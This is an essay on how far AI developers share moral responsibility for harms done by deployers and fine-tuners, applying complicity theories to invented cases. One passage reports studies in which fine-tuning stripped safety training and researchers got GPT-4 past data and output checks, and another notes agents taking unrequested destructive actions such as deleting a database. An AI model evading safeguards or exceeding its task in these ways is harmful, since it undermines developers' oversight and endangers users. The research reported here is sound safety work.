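# How far AI developers are complicit in harms done by those who deploy and fine-tune their models

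## How an AI model passes from its developer to the people who use it

Complicity is responsibility for one's own contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The person who commits the wrong is the principal. A contributor, called an accomplice in law, helps, equips or encourages the principal without committing the wrong. Someone who drives the car for a bank robber is a contributor. A shopkeeper who sold the robber a crowbar, strongly suspecting it would be used in the robbery, may also be one.

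An artificial intelligence (AI) developer is the organisation that trains the original model and decides how others may get it. Many developers hand their models to other people, who adapt them or build products on them, and some of those people do harm. Whether the developer shares responsibility for that harm is both a moral and a legal question. Answering it requires knowing what the developer can still see and change after the handover, and whether it can get the model back.

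### What changes hands

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer or a picture. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that fix how strongly each part of the program acts on the next, rather than on rules written by hand. During training, the developer runs the program over vast quantities of text or images, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

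Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. The fine-tuner, who need not be the developer, adjusts the model's weights by training it on a much smaller set of examples. The aim is to produce a derivative that is better at, for example, drafting contracts or using a language the developer neglected. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

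Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and rules that a developer uses to keep people from doing harm with a model. If a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes, that safeguard is in the weights and is transferred with them. A filter that checks each request, or an employee who reads the suspicious ones, is outside the model and isn't transferred with the weights. Because the refusals come from training, further training can remove them.

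An application programming interface (API) lets customers use a model without having a copy of its weights. The customer's software sends a request over the internet to the model, which runs on the computers of the developer or a hosting company, and receives an answer. A deployer is anyone who puts a model to use in a product or service, whether through an API or by other means. For example, a shop is a deployer if its customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model.

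### Three routes

A developer can release a model as an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or DeepSeek's R1, by publishing its weights for anyone to download, run and change. People often loosely call these models open source, though the developer usually doesn't release the training data or training code.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: watch how people use it, slow down heavy users, spot odd activity, investigate abuse, cut off a user's access, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes models openly, add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer also cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source. The developer's control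 over such a model comes almost entirely before release, when it chooses the training data, tests the model, trains it to refuse certain requests and decides whether to publish it. It can attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, though Partnership on AI warns in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that enforcing one may be difficult.

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft published a speech model that could generate up to 90 minutes of speech in as many as four voices. According to the project page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company removed the code on 5 September after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". But someone had already copied the weights of the largest version on 4 September. A page called *vibevoice-models* offers that copy publicly, along with a community copy of the removed code.

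Bengio and colleagues observe that taking a model off the big hosting sites still stops many casual wrongdoers. The cost of hardware also keeps some people from running the largest models. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) priced the graphics chips for running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at $200,000 or more, but they also note that small models derived from DeepSeek's reasoning model run on a personal computer.

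An API gives the developer much more oversight. The developer can require customers to identify themselves, block any of them at any time, and read a good deal of what they send. OpenAI's documentation for API customers says that it keeps logs for up to 30 days by default. These may contain customers' prompts, the model's responses and the results of classifiers (programs that sort content into categories such as harmless and suspect). With OpenAI's approval, some customers can keep their content out of these logs, but they then become responsible for making sure that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. Even for these customers, OpenAI scans incoming images for child sexual abuse and keeps suspected ones for manual review. What a developer knows about an API customer therefore depends partly on their contract, and a developer that agrees not to look has chosen not to know some of what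 it could have found out.

A developer can't tell from its API logs how customers use a model's outputs. It may see a request for twenty furious messages to a man named Peter without knowing whether Peter is a neighbour or a character in a novel. Tse and colleagues, who otherwise stress how much more control an API gives, accept that providers have only a narrow view of what customers do with a model.

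Developers can easily take access back, and they do so on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover all of Anthropic's services and do not separate out API customers building products. A banned customer still keeps whatever the model has already produced.

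A developer's control over a fine-tuned derivative depends largely on where the new weights are kept. Some developers let customers fine-tune through the API. The derivative then stays on the developer's computers, and the developer receives the training files and can switch the derivative off. Someone who fine-tunes published weights has a new file of their own, which they can publish without telling the developer. Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, held over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones.

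Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it. Williams and colleagues describe a study in which common, harmless training data weakened the safety training of both open-weight models and models behind an API. In another, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, and got past the checks on the training data and on the outputs. A developer that hosts a fine-tuned version of its model may therefore not understand how that version behaves. The fine-tuner, too, often knows little about how the developer built the original, and may not realise that it had safeguards that fine-tuning could weaken.

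| Route | What the developer can know about users | What it can control | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Almost nothing after the download, apart from complaints and news reports | Training, testing, the licence and the decision to publish | Its own download page, but not the copies |
| API access | Who the customer is and, by default, what it sends and receives | Filters, usage limits, terms of use, updates that reach everyone at once | Access, at any time |
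| Derivative made through the API | The same, plus the customer's training files | Which fine-tuning it allows, and the filters around the derivative | Access to the derivative |
| Derivative of published weights | Nothing, unless the fine-tuner publishes it or someone complains | Only what it built into the original, which fine-tuning may undo | Nothing |

These routes can be combined. A hosting company may offer another developer's open-weight model through its own API. The host then keeps the logs and can cut off access, while the developer learns no more about how the model is used than if users ran it themselves.

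### Two neighbouring questions

Complicity differs from a developer's liability for defects in its own consumer product, though the two are easily confused. If a company's own chatbot app gives a user dangerous advice, the company built the app, offered it to the public and ran it, and no other business or fine-tuner made a decision in between. That is a hard question of product safety, but it does not require working out what one party owes for another's wrong.

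AI agents raise a separate problem. An agent is a system that pursues a goal with little or no human oversight, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It may do something nobody asked for, such as deleting a database while tidying up a website. Complicity is difficult to apply in such a case because an accomplice has to be an accomplice to somebody, and no person chose the harmful act. If a person sets an agent to work on a fraud, however, that person is a principal in the ordinary way, and one can ask what the developer contributed.

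### Three invented cases

In case 1, a developer trains an image model to refuse requests for nudity, then publishes its weights. A stranger downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model on photographs of people he knows, and uses it to make sexual images of those people, which he posts online. The developer has never heard of him and could not stop him if it had. It did know, in general, that people use open image models this way.

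In case 2, an API customer builds a harassment tool. A user types in a name, and the tool writes hundreds of abusive messages to that person. Every request passes through the developer's computers, and the logs contain signs of the harassment, such as threats, the same few names repeated, and small variations on one insult. An employee may have read the logs, or a classifier may have flagged them for a review that hasn't happened yet.

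In case 3, a hobbyist fine-tunes an open-weight model on medical conversations, hoping to make it warmer and less evasive. The developer had trained the original model to tell people with alarming symptoms to see a doctor. The fine-tuning weakens this behavior, and the hobbyist does not notice. A company finds the fine-tuned model online and puts it into an app for patients. A man describes his chest pains to the app, reads that he probably has indigestion, stays at home and suffers lasting heart damage.

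Partnership on AI distinguishes deliberate misuse, such as stripping out a safeguard in order to do harm, from reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed action. The stranger and the harassment firm are misusing a model. Nobody in case 3 wanted to hurt anyone, so that case isn't misuse, and it is harder to say who the principal is. The company is the likeliest candidate, if it gave patients a medical product without testing it properly.

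### Control and blame

One starting point for such cases is that each party answers for the decisions it controls. The founder of Drupal, open-source software for running websites, defends this principle in *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on the founder's blog, dri.es. The developer answers for training, testing and release. The company that builds a product answers for what data and tools the system can reach and which of its actions need a person's approval. Users answer for deliberate misuse. By the same reasoning, the Drupal project does not answer for a fraudulent website just because someone built it with Drupal's code, but it does answer for how it handles a security flaw. The founder thinks regulation should let developers publish by default and block a release only if the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would reduce the danger.

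None of this exempts suppliers as a class from responsibility. One of the essay's examples is the American bar, which in many states can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. The bar's control over whether to serve the customer can be enough to make it liable, even though it has no control over the customer's car.

Developers choose how much control to keep over their models, so the principle that responsibility follows control could, if read carelessly, reward them for giving it up. On that reading, a developer could publish a model's weights, lose the ability to shut it off, and be held less responsible for what followed. Drupal's founder avoids this by counting the release itself among the developer's decisions, and he allows that with a sufficiently dangerous model, it might be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. That seems right, but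 the argument then depends largely on what a developer owes to strangers when it releases a model, which the idea of control does not settle.

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that blaming users lets companies avoid responsibility. If a company releases a tool with a warning to check its output and something goes wrong, the fault seems to lie with whoever failed to check. They point to the warnings in the companion apps Character.ai and Replika, and ask why apps so misleading that they need such warnings are freely available to teenagers. They do not claim that users bear no responsibility. Drawing on studies of how people argue about climate change, they also contend that policy debate has limited room, and that talk of individual fault tends to crowd out talk of what companies and governments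 should do.

Their examples come mostly from companies' own products, where the person blamed is often also the person hurt. These examples do not apply well to case 1, where the stranger is not a confused teenager and no conversational interface encouraged him to do wrong. Their insistence that the burden stay with companies "creating tools that are so easily misused" does apply, since the developer in case 1 created such a tool and gave it away. Drupal's founder would presumably ask what testing the developer did first, and Maitra and colleagues would ask why the model was available at all. Answering either question might reveal grounds for blaming the developer, but neither answer would explain why the supplier of a tool should share the blame when an adult freely decides to do wrong with it.

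## What makes someone complicit in another's wrong

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold that a supplier shares the blame for what an adult freely does with a tool if the supplier knew, or should have found out, that it was helping with a wrong, even if it did not want the harm. Many of their examples concern aid workers and doctors who must deal with militias or torturers to reach the people who need them. A developer that publishes a useful model, knowing that some people will abuse it, faces a milder version of the same problem.

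Lepora and Goodin separate several questions that people tend to conflate when they accuse someone of complicity. They ask whether she contributed to the wrong, whether she is responsible for contributing, how bad her contribution was, and whether contributing was still the right thing to do on balance. Someone can contribute to a terrible wrong even though she had no better option.

### Contributors, co-principals and bystanders

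Co-principals commit a wrong together. Each one's act is part of the wrong, and each is fully responsible for it. A contributor's act only helps to bring the wrong about. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a précis of their book, Lepora and Goodin require the contribution to be "of a causal (or potentially causal) sort". On this view, people whose acts could not have helped are not complicit, though they may be to blame for something else.

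*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, counts a getaway driver who belongs to the gang as a co-principal, because he has adopted the gang's plan and carries out part of it. A shopkeeper who sells the gang a crowbar is only a contributor. The summary also applies the distinction to computing. A researcher who develops a better face-recognition algorithm contributes to the harm that others later do with it, and may be blameless. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. Most AI developers are closer to the researcher, but one that fine-tuned a model to a persecuting government's specification would be hard to distinguish from the consultants.

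Lepora and Goodin also distinguish several terms that people use interchangeably. Conspirators make the wrongful plan together. Someone who helps to plan a robbery but backs out before the day is a co-principal in the conspiracy but only a contributor to the robbery. Collaborators go along with a plan they didn't help to make, like a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. Conniving is tacitly assenting to a wrong by seeing it and letting it pass. Condoning is forgiving a wrong once it is over. Neither is complicity unless it helps the wrongdoer, as it does when a thief steals again because he knows that a witness won't report him. Lepora and Goodin call contributions that fit none of these terms "complicity simpliciter", or plain complicity.

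Lepora and Goodin apply these terms at greatest length to the refugee camps outside Rwanda after the genocide of 1994. The forces that had carried out the genocide controlled the camps, diverted aid and used the refugees as a human shield. Lepora and Goodin class the leaders of these forces as co-principals in that abuse, and the government of Zaire, which let the forces cross the border with heavy weapons, as a collaborator. They think some aid workers connived, such as the nurse who said, "I close my eyes and I treat people." They consider conniving too weak a word for the aid organisations, which knew that the militias would siphon off supplies and went on providing them, so they class these as complicit simpliciter.

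A similar distinction applies to Case 2, the harassment tool. A rival company that noticed the tool and kept quiet would at most be conniving. The developer does more than connive, even if it carefully avoids looking at its logs, because it supplies the model that writes the harassers' messages.

### The dimensions of complicity

For Lepora and Goodin, a contributor is to blame for complicity only if she acts voluntarily, knows that she is contributing, and knows that what she is contributing to is wrong. Ignorance does not excuse her, they say, if she "could and should have known", meaning that it was possible to find out and she ought to have spent the time and effort. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) applies a comparable standard to companies whose civilian AI systems are likely to end up in armed conflict, and holds them responsible for addressing the outcomes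 they could reasonably foresee. It is harder to say how much a developer must know about a particular user.

Nothing on this list requires the contributor to share the wrongdoer's aim. Lepora and Goodin imagine a woman who wants to drug her husband so that he sleeps while she sees her lover. She pays a doctor a huge sum to prescribe the drug. The doctor doesn't care whether the plan works, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to buy another. Lepora and Goodin still consider him complicit. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, who bases complicity on an intention to take part in a joint act, would require something more before calling the doctor complicit. If Lepora and Goodin are right, a company that sells API access to a customer it knows is running a harassment service can't clear itself by saying it only wanted the fees.

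How much someone contributed also depends on several other dimensions. One is centrality, the share of possible routes to the wrong that need the contribution, weighted by each route's probability. Lepora and Goodin write it as the ratio of pM to pN, where N is the number of possible routes, M is the number that need the contribution, and p stands for the probabilities. Suppose the stranger in case 1 might have made his images with this developer's model (probability 0.5), another open model (0.3) or a ready-made app (0.2). Publishing the weights was necessary only for the first route, so its centrality is 0.5. Lepora and Goodin assess all these dimensions by what the contributor could have expected when acting, so a back-up assassin who never has to fire has still made a potential contribution.

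Proximity is how close a contribution is to the wrong in the chain of events. If many accidents and choices lie between the two, the contribution is less certain to lead to the wrong, and Lepora and Goodin reduce the contributor's responsibility accordingly. A distant contribution can still count heavily if it is irreversible and locks in what follows. Publishing a model's weights is distant but irreversible, while providing API access is close to the harm and easy to withdraw. Because access is easy to withdraw, each day of it is a smaller contribution, but a developer that leaves a harasser connected for a month has contributed every day of that month.

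People have a planning role if they help design the wrong rather than follow someone else's design. An ordinary API developer has no planning role in the harassment firm's scheme, but it would have one if its sales engineers suggested ways to vary the insults to get past victims' spam filters. Lepora and Goodin also consider timing, since help after the event matters only if it sustains further wrongs. They also look at responsiveness, which is how far the contributor adjusts her conduct to help the plan succeed.

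Shared purpose is also a matter of degree. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the account to fertility clinics and lists three parts of shared purpose: how far the contributor's purposes overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strong the shared purpose is, and how far it guides what the contributor does.

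### The formula for blame

Lepora and Goodin make blame for an act of complicity a function of four things: the badness of the principal's wrong, the contributor's responsibility for contributing, the size of the contribution, and the extent of shared purpose. That general statement leaves open how the four combine. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the combination in symbols:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

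CB is the contributor's blame, BF is the badness factor and SP is shared purpose. RF, the responsibility factor, depends on voluntariness (V), knowledge of contributing (Kc) and knowledge of the wrong (Kw). CF, the contribution factor, is made up of centrality, proximity, reversibility, timing, planning role and responsiveness. Stanbury and colleagues list the same components for RF, CF and SP. In the book's text, a contributor who is not responsible has no blame for complicity. The role of RF also fits this, because both halves of the sum are zero when RF is zero.

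BF measures how bad the wrong was, regardless of how much the principal is to blame. In one of the book's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress, so Sam is more to blame. Likewise, in case 3, the medical app, the company that deployed the model may have been careless rather than wicked, but the patient's heart damage is just as bad. A contributor's blame would start from how serious the wrong to the patient was.

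The figures below are guesses that illustrate how the formula behaves. BF and SP range from 0 to 10, and RF and CF from 0 to 1.

| Input | Case 1 | Case 2, logs unread | Case 2, an employee has read the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness (BF) | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Responsibility (RF) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contribution (CF) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared purpose (SP) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blame (CB) | 0.84 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

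In case 1 the developer published the weights voluntarily and knew that making sexual images of people without their consent is wrong, but it knew only in general terms that someone would do so, so its RF is 0.6. Its contribution starts from a centrality of 0.5. Irreversibility raises that somewhat, but the stranger did so much of the work himself that the final figure is 0.2. In case 2 the model writes every message, though the firm could have found another supplier. The developer that hasn't read its logs gets an RF of 0.5, on the assumption that it should have been checking them but had no specific warning.

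In case 2, knowledge matters most, because reading the logs and doing nothing doubles the blame. In case 1, contribution matters more. If the stranger had no other model to use, CF might rise to 0.6 and blame to 2.52, the same as for the developer that read its logs. The difference in badness affects the result less because both wrongs are serious and roughly comparable. It would matter more if the wrong were a mass poisoning, which any sensible scale would place more than three points above the images. A very large BF can outweigh a very small CF, and the result then depends on a tiny probability that nobody knows well.

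### Problems with the arithmetic

Nobody can measure most of these inputs. A developer can survey the other available models before it publishes, but it cannot know that the stranger was 50% likely to choose its own. The definition of centrality is also disputable. The figure of 0.5 is the probability that the stranger would take the route through this model, for which the release was necessary. Centrality could instead be the probability that the stranger would have given up if this model had not existed, which might be one in ten. Developers who stress that similar models were already available will prefer the smaller number, and Lepora and Goodin's text offers some support for each reading.

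The components of CF also overlap. Proximity matters to Lepora and Goodin largely because a distant act is less certain to end in the wrong, and irreversibility matters because it makes the sequence harder to stop. Both partly reflect how probable the wrong is, which centrality already takes into account. Someone with a planning role is also likely to share the wrongdoer's purpose, so the same attitude can raise the score twice. Lepora and Goodin acknowledge that the factors may interact, but their formula has no rule for adjusting one to account for another.

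It is also hard to decide what to count as the wrong. The developer in case 1 made one decision to publish, and hundreds of strangers may have abused the result. If each abuse scores 0.84, should the scores be added up? Lepora and Goodin's précis lists frequency among the things that affect a contribution's weight, but a release is one act with many consequences. *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan's paper on groups that do harm, distinguishes the scope of an agent's blame from its degree. A single total would not show whether a developer was slightly to blame for many wrongs or gravely to blame for one.

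Multiplication is easier to defend for some factors than for others. An RF of zero reduces blame to zero, which makes sense for someone who acted under duress or couldn't have known. Multiplying BF by CF is also reasonable, since a small part in an atrocity may be as grave as a large part in a theft. But the formula then implies that half the contribution to a wrong twice as bad earns exactly the same blame, and few people's moral judgements are that regular. The book's reviewer in *Ethics & International Affairs* found the framework ["a bit clunky"](#) but thought it would help people to think through their predicament.

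The shared-purpose half of the sum is a bigger problem because the formula doesn't fix the scale for SP. Suppose the developer in case 1 had marketed its model for undressing people, so that RF is 1 and SP is half its maximum. If the maximum is 10, the developer's blame is (1 × 7 × 0.2) + (1 × 5) = 6.4, far above the 2.5 for the developer that read its logs. If the maximum is 1, its blame is 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9, which is below 2.5. The formula therefore can't rank these two developers.

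That half of the formula also leaves out how bad the wrong is. On the longer scale, a developer that shared the purpose of a trivial wrong (BF = 1) would score 5.2, twice as much as the developer that knowingly served the harassers. Lepora and Millum (2011) avoid this result in *The Tortured Patient*, an earlier article on doctors and torture. They make complicity depend on assistance and shared intention, and its wrongness depend on how bad the principal's act is. One way to write that is RF × BF × (CF + SP), with SP on a scale to 1. The trivial wrong then scores 0.7 and the marketed undressing model 4.9, which is much more believable. A drawback of the article's account is that a man who joins a neo-Nazi party and does nothing else can be complicit in its violence merely by sharing its goals. The later book requires at least a potential contribution.

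For most developers SP is zero, so blame is RF × BF × CF, which can still be large. A developer's sincere dislike of abuse doesn't reduce it, because SP can't be negative. A usage policy that forbids harassment reduces blame only if it reduces the contribution, for example because the developer enforces it. The remaining blame looks much like ordinary responsibility for taking risks, and Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, argues that most complicity is responsibility of this kind. On this view, asking a friend to kill an enemy, with a 60% chance that he will, creates the same basis for liability as building a killing machine that works 60% of the time. But in both examples the person wants the enemy dead, so the comparison doesn't show that an unwilling contributor is equally to blame.

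A score of zero for shared purpose (SP) is less certain when the contributor is paid. Lepora and Millum describe a doctor who treats a prisoner so that torturers can continue, and who says she was only doing her job. They reply that she did intend to help the torturers, since that was how she earned her pay. The doctor in the book who sold the prescription was also paid, yet he supposedly shared no purpose with the wife. A developer that keeps a known harasser as a customer for the revenue could therefore score zero for SP on the book's reasoning but more than zero on the article's.

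### When contributing is the lesser evil

The book opens with a young soldier in a war-torn country asking Lepora, after a medical talk, whether he should use condoms when he raped. She said yes, because a rape without infection or unwanted pregnancy is less terrible than a rape with them, but she wondered afterwards whether her answer had made her complicit. Lepora and Goodin think that people in such positions should admit that they are contributing to a wrong, even when their intentions are good and contributing is the best thing they can do. Lepora and Millum give the example of Oskar Schindler, who used factories that supplied the Nazi war effort to save more than 1,200 Jewish workers. He was complicit, but they think it would have been a mistake for him to refuse to contribute.

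A developer can make the same kind of defence by saying that its image model helps designers, teachers and people who can't draw, and that these benefits outweigh what a few strangers do with it. Under Lepora and Goodin's account this could be a good defence, but it has to compare the release with the alternatives. If the developer could have kept nearly all the benefits by offering the model through an API, or by leaving nude images out of the training data, the benefits don't justify publishing it as it was. The aid organisations in the Rwandan camps show how a contributor can be justified in one decision and not in another. Lepora and Goodin defend the medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic, but they are much more critical of the decision to set up the camps without separating militias from civilians, which made the later abuse possible and was almost impossible to undo.

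The developer's own profit does little to justify complicity. Lepora and Millum say that a doctor's pay or promotion is no justification for complicity in torture. They also give great weight to what the victim wants. A prisoner may ask for treatment even though it will allow the torture to resume, and a doctor who treats him for that reason is only minimally complicit. Schindler's workers also wanted him to keep his position. The people in the stranger's images made no such request, and they may never use the model. A benefit to designers might still outweigh the harm to the people in the images, but the developer can't claim to have acted on behalf of those people.

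One objection is that a justified act leaves nothing to answer for. If publishing the model was right, it seems perverse to blame the developer for doing it. Gregory Mellema treats blameless complicity as a contradiction in terms, according to a review of his book *Complicity and Moral Accountability*. The reviewer objects that this sets aside whether helping would be justified, rather than merely excusable afterwards, which is the question that matters to someone deciding whether to help. A review of Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* raises the opposite worry, that some readers will find the book too liberal or too consequentialist, meaning too ready to let good results settle the matter.

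Lepora and Goodin answer that the blame is *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the contributor but can be outweighed by other considerations. They add that the amounts of good and bad still matter after one is subtracted from the other. In their example, a choice with 4 units of good and 2 of bad has the same net value as one with 1,002 of good and 1,000 of bad, but anyone who sees no difference between them has missed something. This is a convincing reason for regret and care, but a weaker reason for blame. The objection that a developer with a complete justification deserves no blame seems right.

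Even if the developer's contribution is justified, it may still have obligations. An ambulance driver who rightly scrapes a parked car on the way to hospital should still leave a note for its owner. Lepora and Millum require justified contributors to keep their contribution as small as they can. If a prisoner asks a doctor to keep him alive and she certifies his heart condition, she should leave out the fears that his torturers could exploit. Stanbury and colleagues add that a contributor may need to challenge the practice, reduce her part in it, or at least declare and justify that part while raising her concerns. They say a token gesture isn't enough. For the developer in case 1, this could mean removing the training images most useful for abuse, publishing what it learns about misuse, and paying for tools that help the people in the pictures get them taken down.

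## Whether a contributor must make a difference to the harm

A developer accused of complicity may argue that its release made no difference, rather than try to justify it. It may say that another company would have published an equally good model, and that the same people would have used it to do the same harm. Arms dealers make much the same argument about their weapons. If this defence works, it clears almost every developer with a competitor.

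### The no-difference argument

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. If this developer had held its model back, people could have got a comparable model from another developer.
2. The people who misused this model would have misused the other one instead.
3. They would have done the same harm with it, to the same victims and at about the same time.
4. A developer is answerable for a harm only if the harm would have been absent or smaller without its release.

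It follows that this developer is not answerable for the harm.

Premises 1 to 3 are predictions about rivals and offenders, and they are sometimes close to true. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical know-how about biological risks. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best proprietary ones, so a company that published a leading model now could give offenders something they would otherwise have waited months for. Offenders may also find a rival's model harder to run or fine-tune.

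Premise 4 is a moral principle, and it is false for people who commit wrongs themselves. Suppose two gunmen fire at once and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. The victim would still have died if only one of them had fired, so premise 4 clears them both. This is a case of overdetermination, in which a harm has more than one sufficient cause, so no single cause is necessary.

Contributors to a harm are a harder case than the people who do it. A gunman is responsible for a killing because he did it. The woman who lent him the gun killed nobody, and her connection to the death is her effect on what he did. If he would have shot the same victim at the same time with another gun, it isn't obvious what she is responsible for.

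### Gardner's arms dealer

The legal philosopher John Gardner holds in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that principals and accomplices both change what happens in the world, but accomplices do it through principals, by changing the difference that principals make. On his view, help that has no effect on the principal is only an attempt to help, which may be wrong but isn't complicity.

That seems to clear anyone whose help was real but unnecessary, such as someone who lends tools to a burglar who would have got in without them. Gardner gives two replies. The first is that a helper can seldom be sure her help is unnecessary, and the risk that it will make the difference justifies a general rule against helping wrongdoers. The second, which Gardner considers deeper, would hold even if she were sure. It starts with the example of an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons,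 somebody else would.

Gardner accepts that the total number of arms deals may be the same whether or not the dealer sells, since his deals replace those a competitor would have made. But the dealer can't offset his own deals against the ones he prevented, because he has to justify only his own. He may cite the competitor's deals in his defence only if he sold weapons in order to prevent them, and plainly he didn't. Gardner reasons in the same way about the burglar's friend, who contributed to one burglary and prevented another. She can cite the one she prevented only if preventing it was part of her reason for acting.

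Gardner thinks that doing wrong can be justified when it prevents much more wrongdoing by others. In his example, kidnappers will torture a hundred people unless their captive tortures one, and he thinks the captive would be justified in doing it. A developer could therefore have a good defence if it published a model without dangerous training data in order to draw people away from a rival's less careful one, and if the plan worked. The model might well attract designers and students, but the stranger in case 1, who wants sexual images of people he knows, would have strong reason to stay with the rival's.

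Gardner's reply is weakest in its adding and subtracting. If a woman gives a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of his green one, she has in a sense replaced a murder in green with a murder in red, but she hasn't helped him kill. Gardner needs a way to distinguish real help from a mere change in the description of the crime. The distinction is easy to draw for most misuse of AI, because the model makes the images or writes the threats. It is harder to draw when a fraudster asks a model to correct the spelling in a letter he could have sent anyway.

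### The withheld telegram

In *State v. Tally*, an Alabama case of 1894, four brothers named Skelton rode to the next town to kill a man named Ross. Someone tried to warn Ross by telegram. Tally, the Skeltons' brother-in-law, ordered the telegraph operator not to deliver the message, and the brothers found Ross and shot him. The state could not prove that the warning would have saved his life. The judges still held that Tally was an accomplice to murder, because it was enough that his help had deprived Ross of "a single chance of life".

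Under premise 4, Tally would go free unless someone could show that Ross would otherwise have escaped. Few people would accept that, though their reasons may differ. Kutz, who bases complicity on an intention to take part, thinks such cases show that an accomplice need not cause anything. If Ross would have died anyway, Tally's order made no difference, but on Kutz's view Tally is still complicit because he did the kind of thing that could have helped the killers, and did it in order to help them.

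In the New Zealand case *Larkin v. Police*, Larkin overheard some men planning to burgle a liquor store and, without telling them, went to keep watch outside. He came too late to be an accomplice to the burglary, but the court thought that silent help could have made him one. If he had come in time but never needed to shout a warning, he would have made no difference to the burglary, and many people would still call him an accomplice.

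Kutz therefore rejects premise 4, but this weakens AI developers' defence less than one might expect. On his view, Tally and Larkin are complicit largely because of what they were trying to do, and most developers aren't trying to help anybody harass or defraud. Anyone who argues that a developer is complicit without relying on a causal link has to rely on intention, and an ordinary developer may have little intention of that kind.

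Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, argues that Tally did help cause the death. If the brothers' determination and skill did not guarantee that Ross would die, but their efforts and Tally's order together did, then the order was not redundant, even if Ross would probably have died without it. Kaiserman thinks the judges were reasoning this way when they wrote about a lost chance.

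### Causing by degrees

This reading of *Tally* rests on Kaiserman's general account of causes. He holds that several events together cause an effect if they were jointly enough to bring it about in the circumstances and no smaller group of them would have been enough. Suppose three professors vote unanimously for a new head of department, and two votes would have sufficed. No single vote was necessary or sufficient, but any two votes were just enough, so each vote was one of the causes. Similarly, a trader who knowingly sells a gun to a murderer contributes to causing the death but doesn't cause it by herself, because the buyer could still lose the gun or change his mind.

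Contributions can be larger or smaller. Kaiserman measures one by how close each event came to being enough on its own:

contribution of X₁ = P(Y | X₁) ÷ [P(Y | X₁) + P(Y | X₂) + … + P(Y | Xₙ)]

Here Y is the harm, X₁ to Xₙ are the events that jointly caused it, and P(Y | X₁) is the probability of the harm given X₁ and the background conditions.

Some invented figures illustrate this for case 1. Let the two causes be the publication of the weights and the stranger's decision to make the images. Before he decides, there is only a 10% chance that he will, so the probability of the harm given publication is 0.1. Once he has decided, he will very probably succeed, say with probability 0.9, because other models are easy to find. The developer's contribution is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1. If no other model would do, and there was only a 30% chance of the developer publishing this one, the probability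 of the harm given the stranger's decision falls to 0.3, and the developer's contribution rises to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25.

Kaiserman makes the same point about guns. Where guns are easy to buy, the person who sells one to a murderer contributes less than the person who tells him where his hidden victim lives. Anyone who freely and culpably contributes to a harm is partly responsible for it and, other things being equal, in proportion to the contribution. This doesn't reduce the principal's responsibility. On this account, the availability of other models reduces a developer's responsibility without removing it, which is more believable than what premise 4 implies.

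The account does worst where the no-difference argument is strongest. If the stranger was certain to succeed with another model, his decision was enough by itself, and the release counts as redundant. Kaiserman could avoid this by leaving the other models out of the background conditions, but he treats the choice of those conditions as a separate question, and here the whole result depends on it. The measure also depends on how one describes the harm. This particular stranger was unlikely to make images of these people, but it was close to certain that somebody would make such images with a popular open model, so the release was nearly enough by itself for the more general harm.

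### Harms with many contributors

Kutz's best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and each could say that the city would have burned without him. Kutz concludes that their responsibility can't rest on causation. But an airman's excuse doesn't show that he played no part in causing the fire. He may have helped to cause it even though it would have happened anyway, unless a cause must be something without which the effect would not have happened. Even if a cause must meet that condition, it may be enough that without him the city would have burned a little differently, or at a slightly different time.

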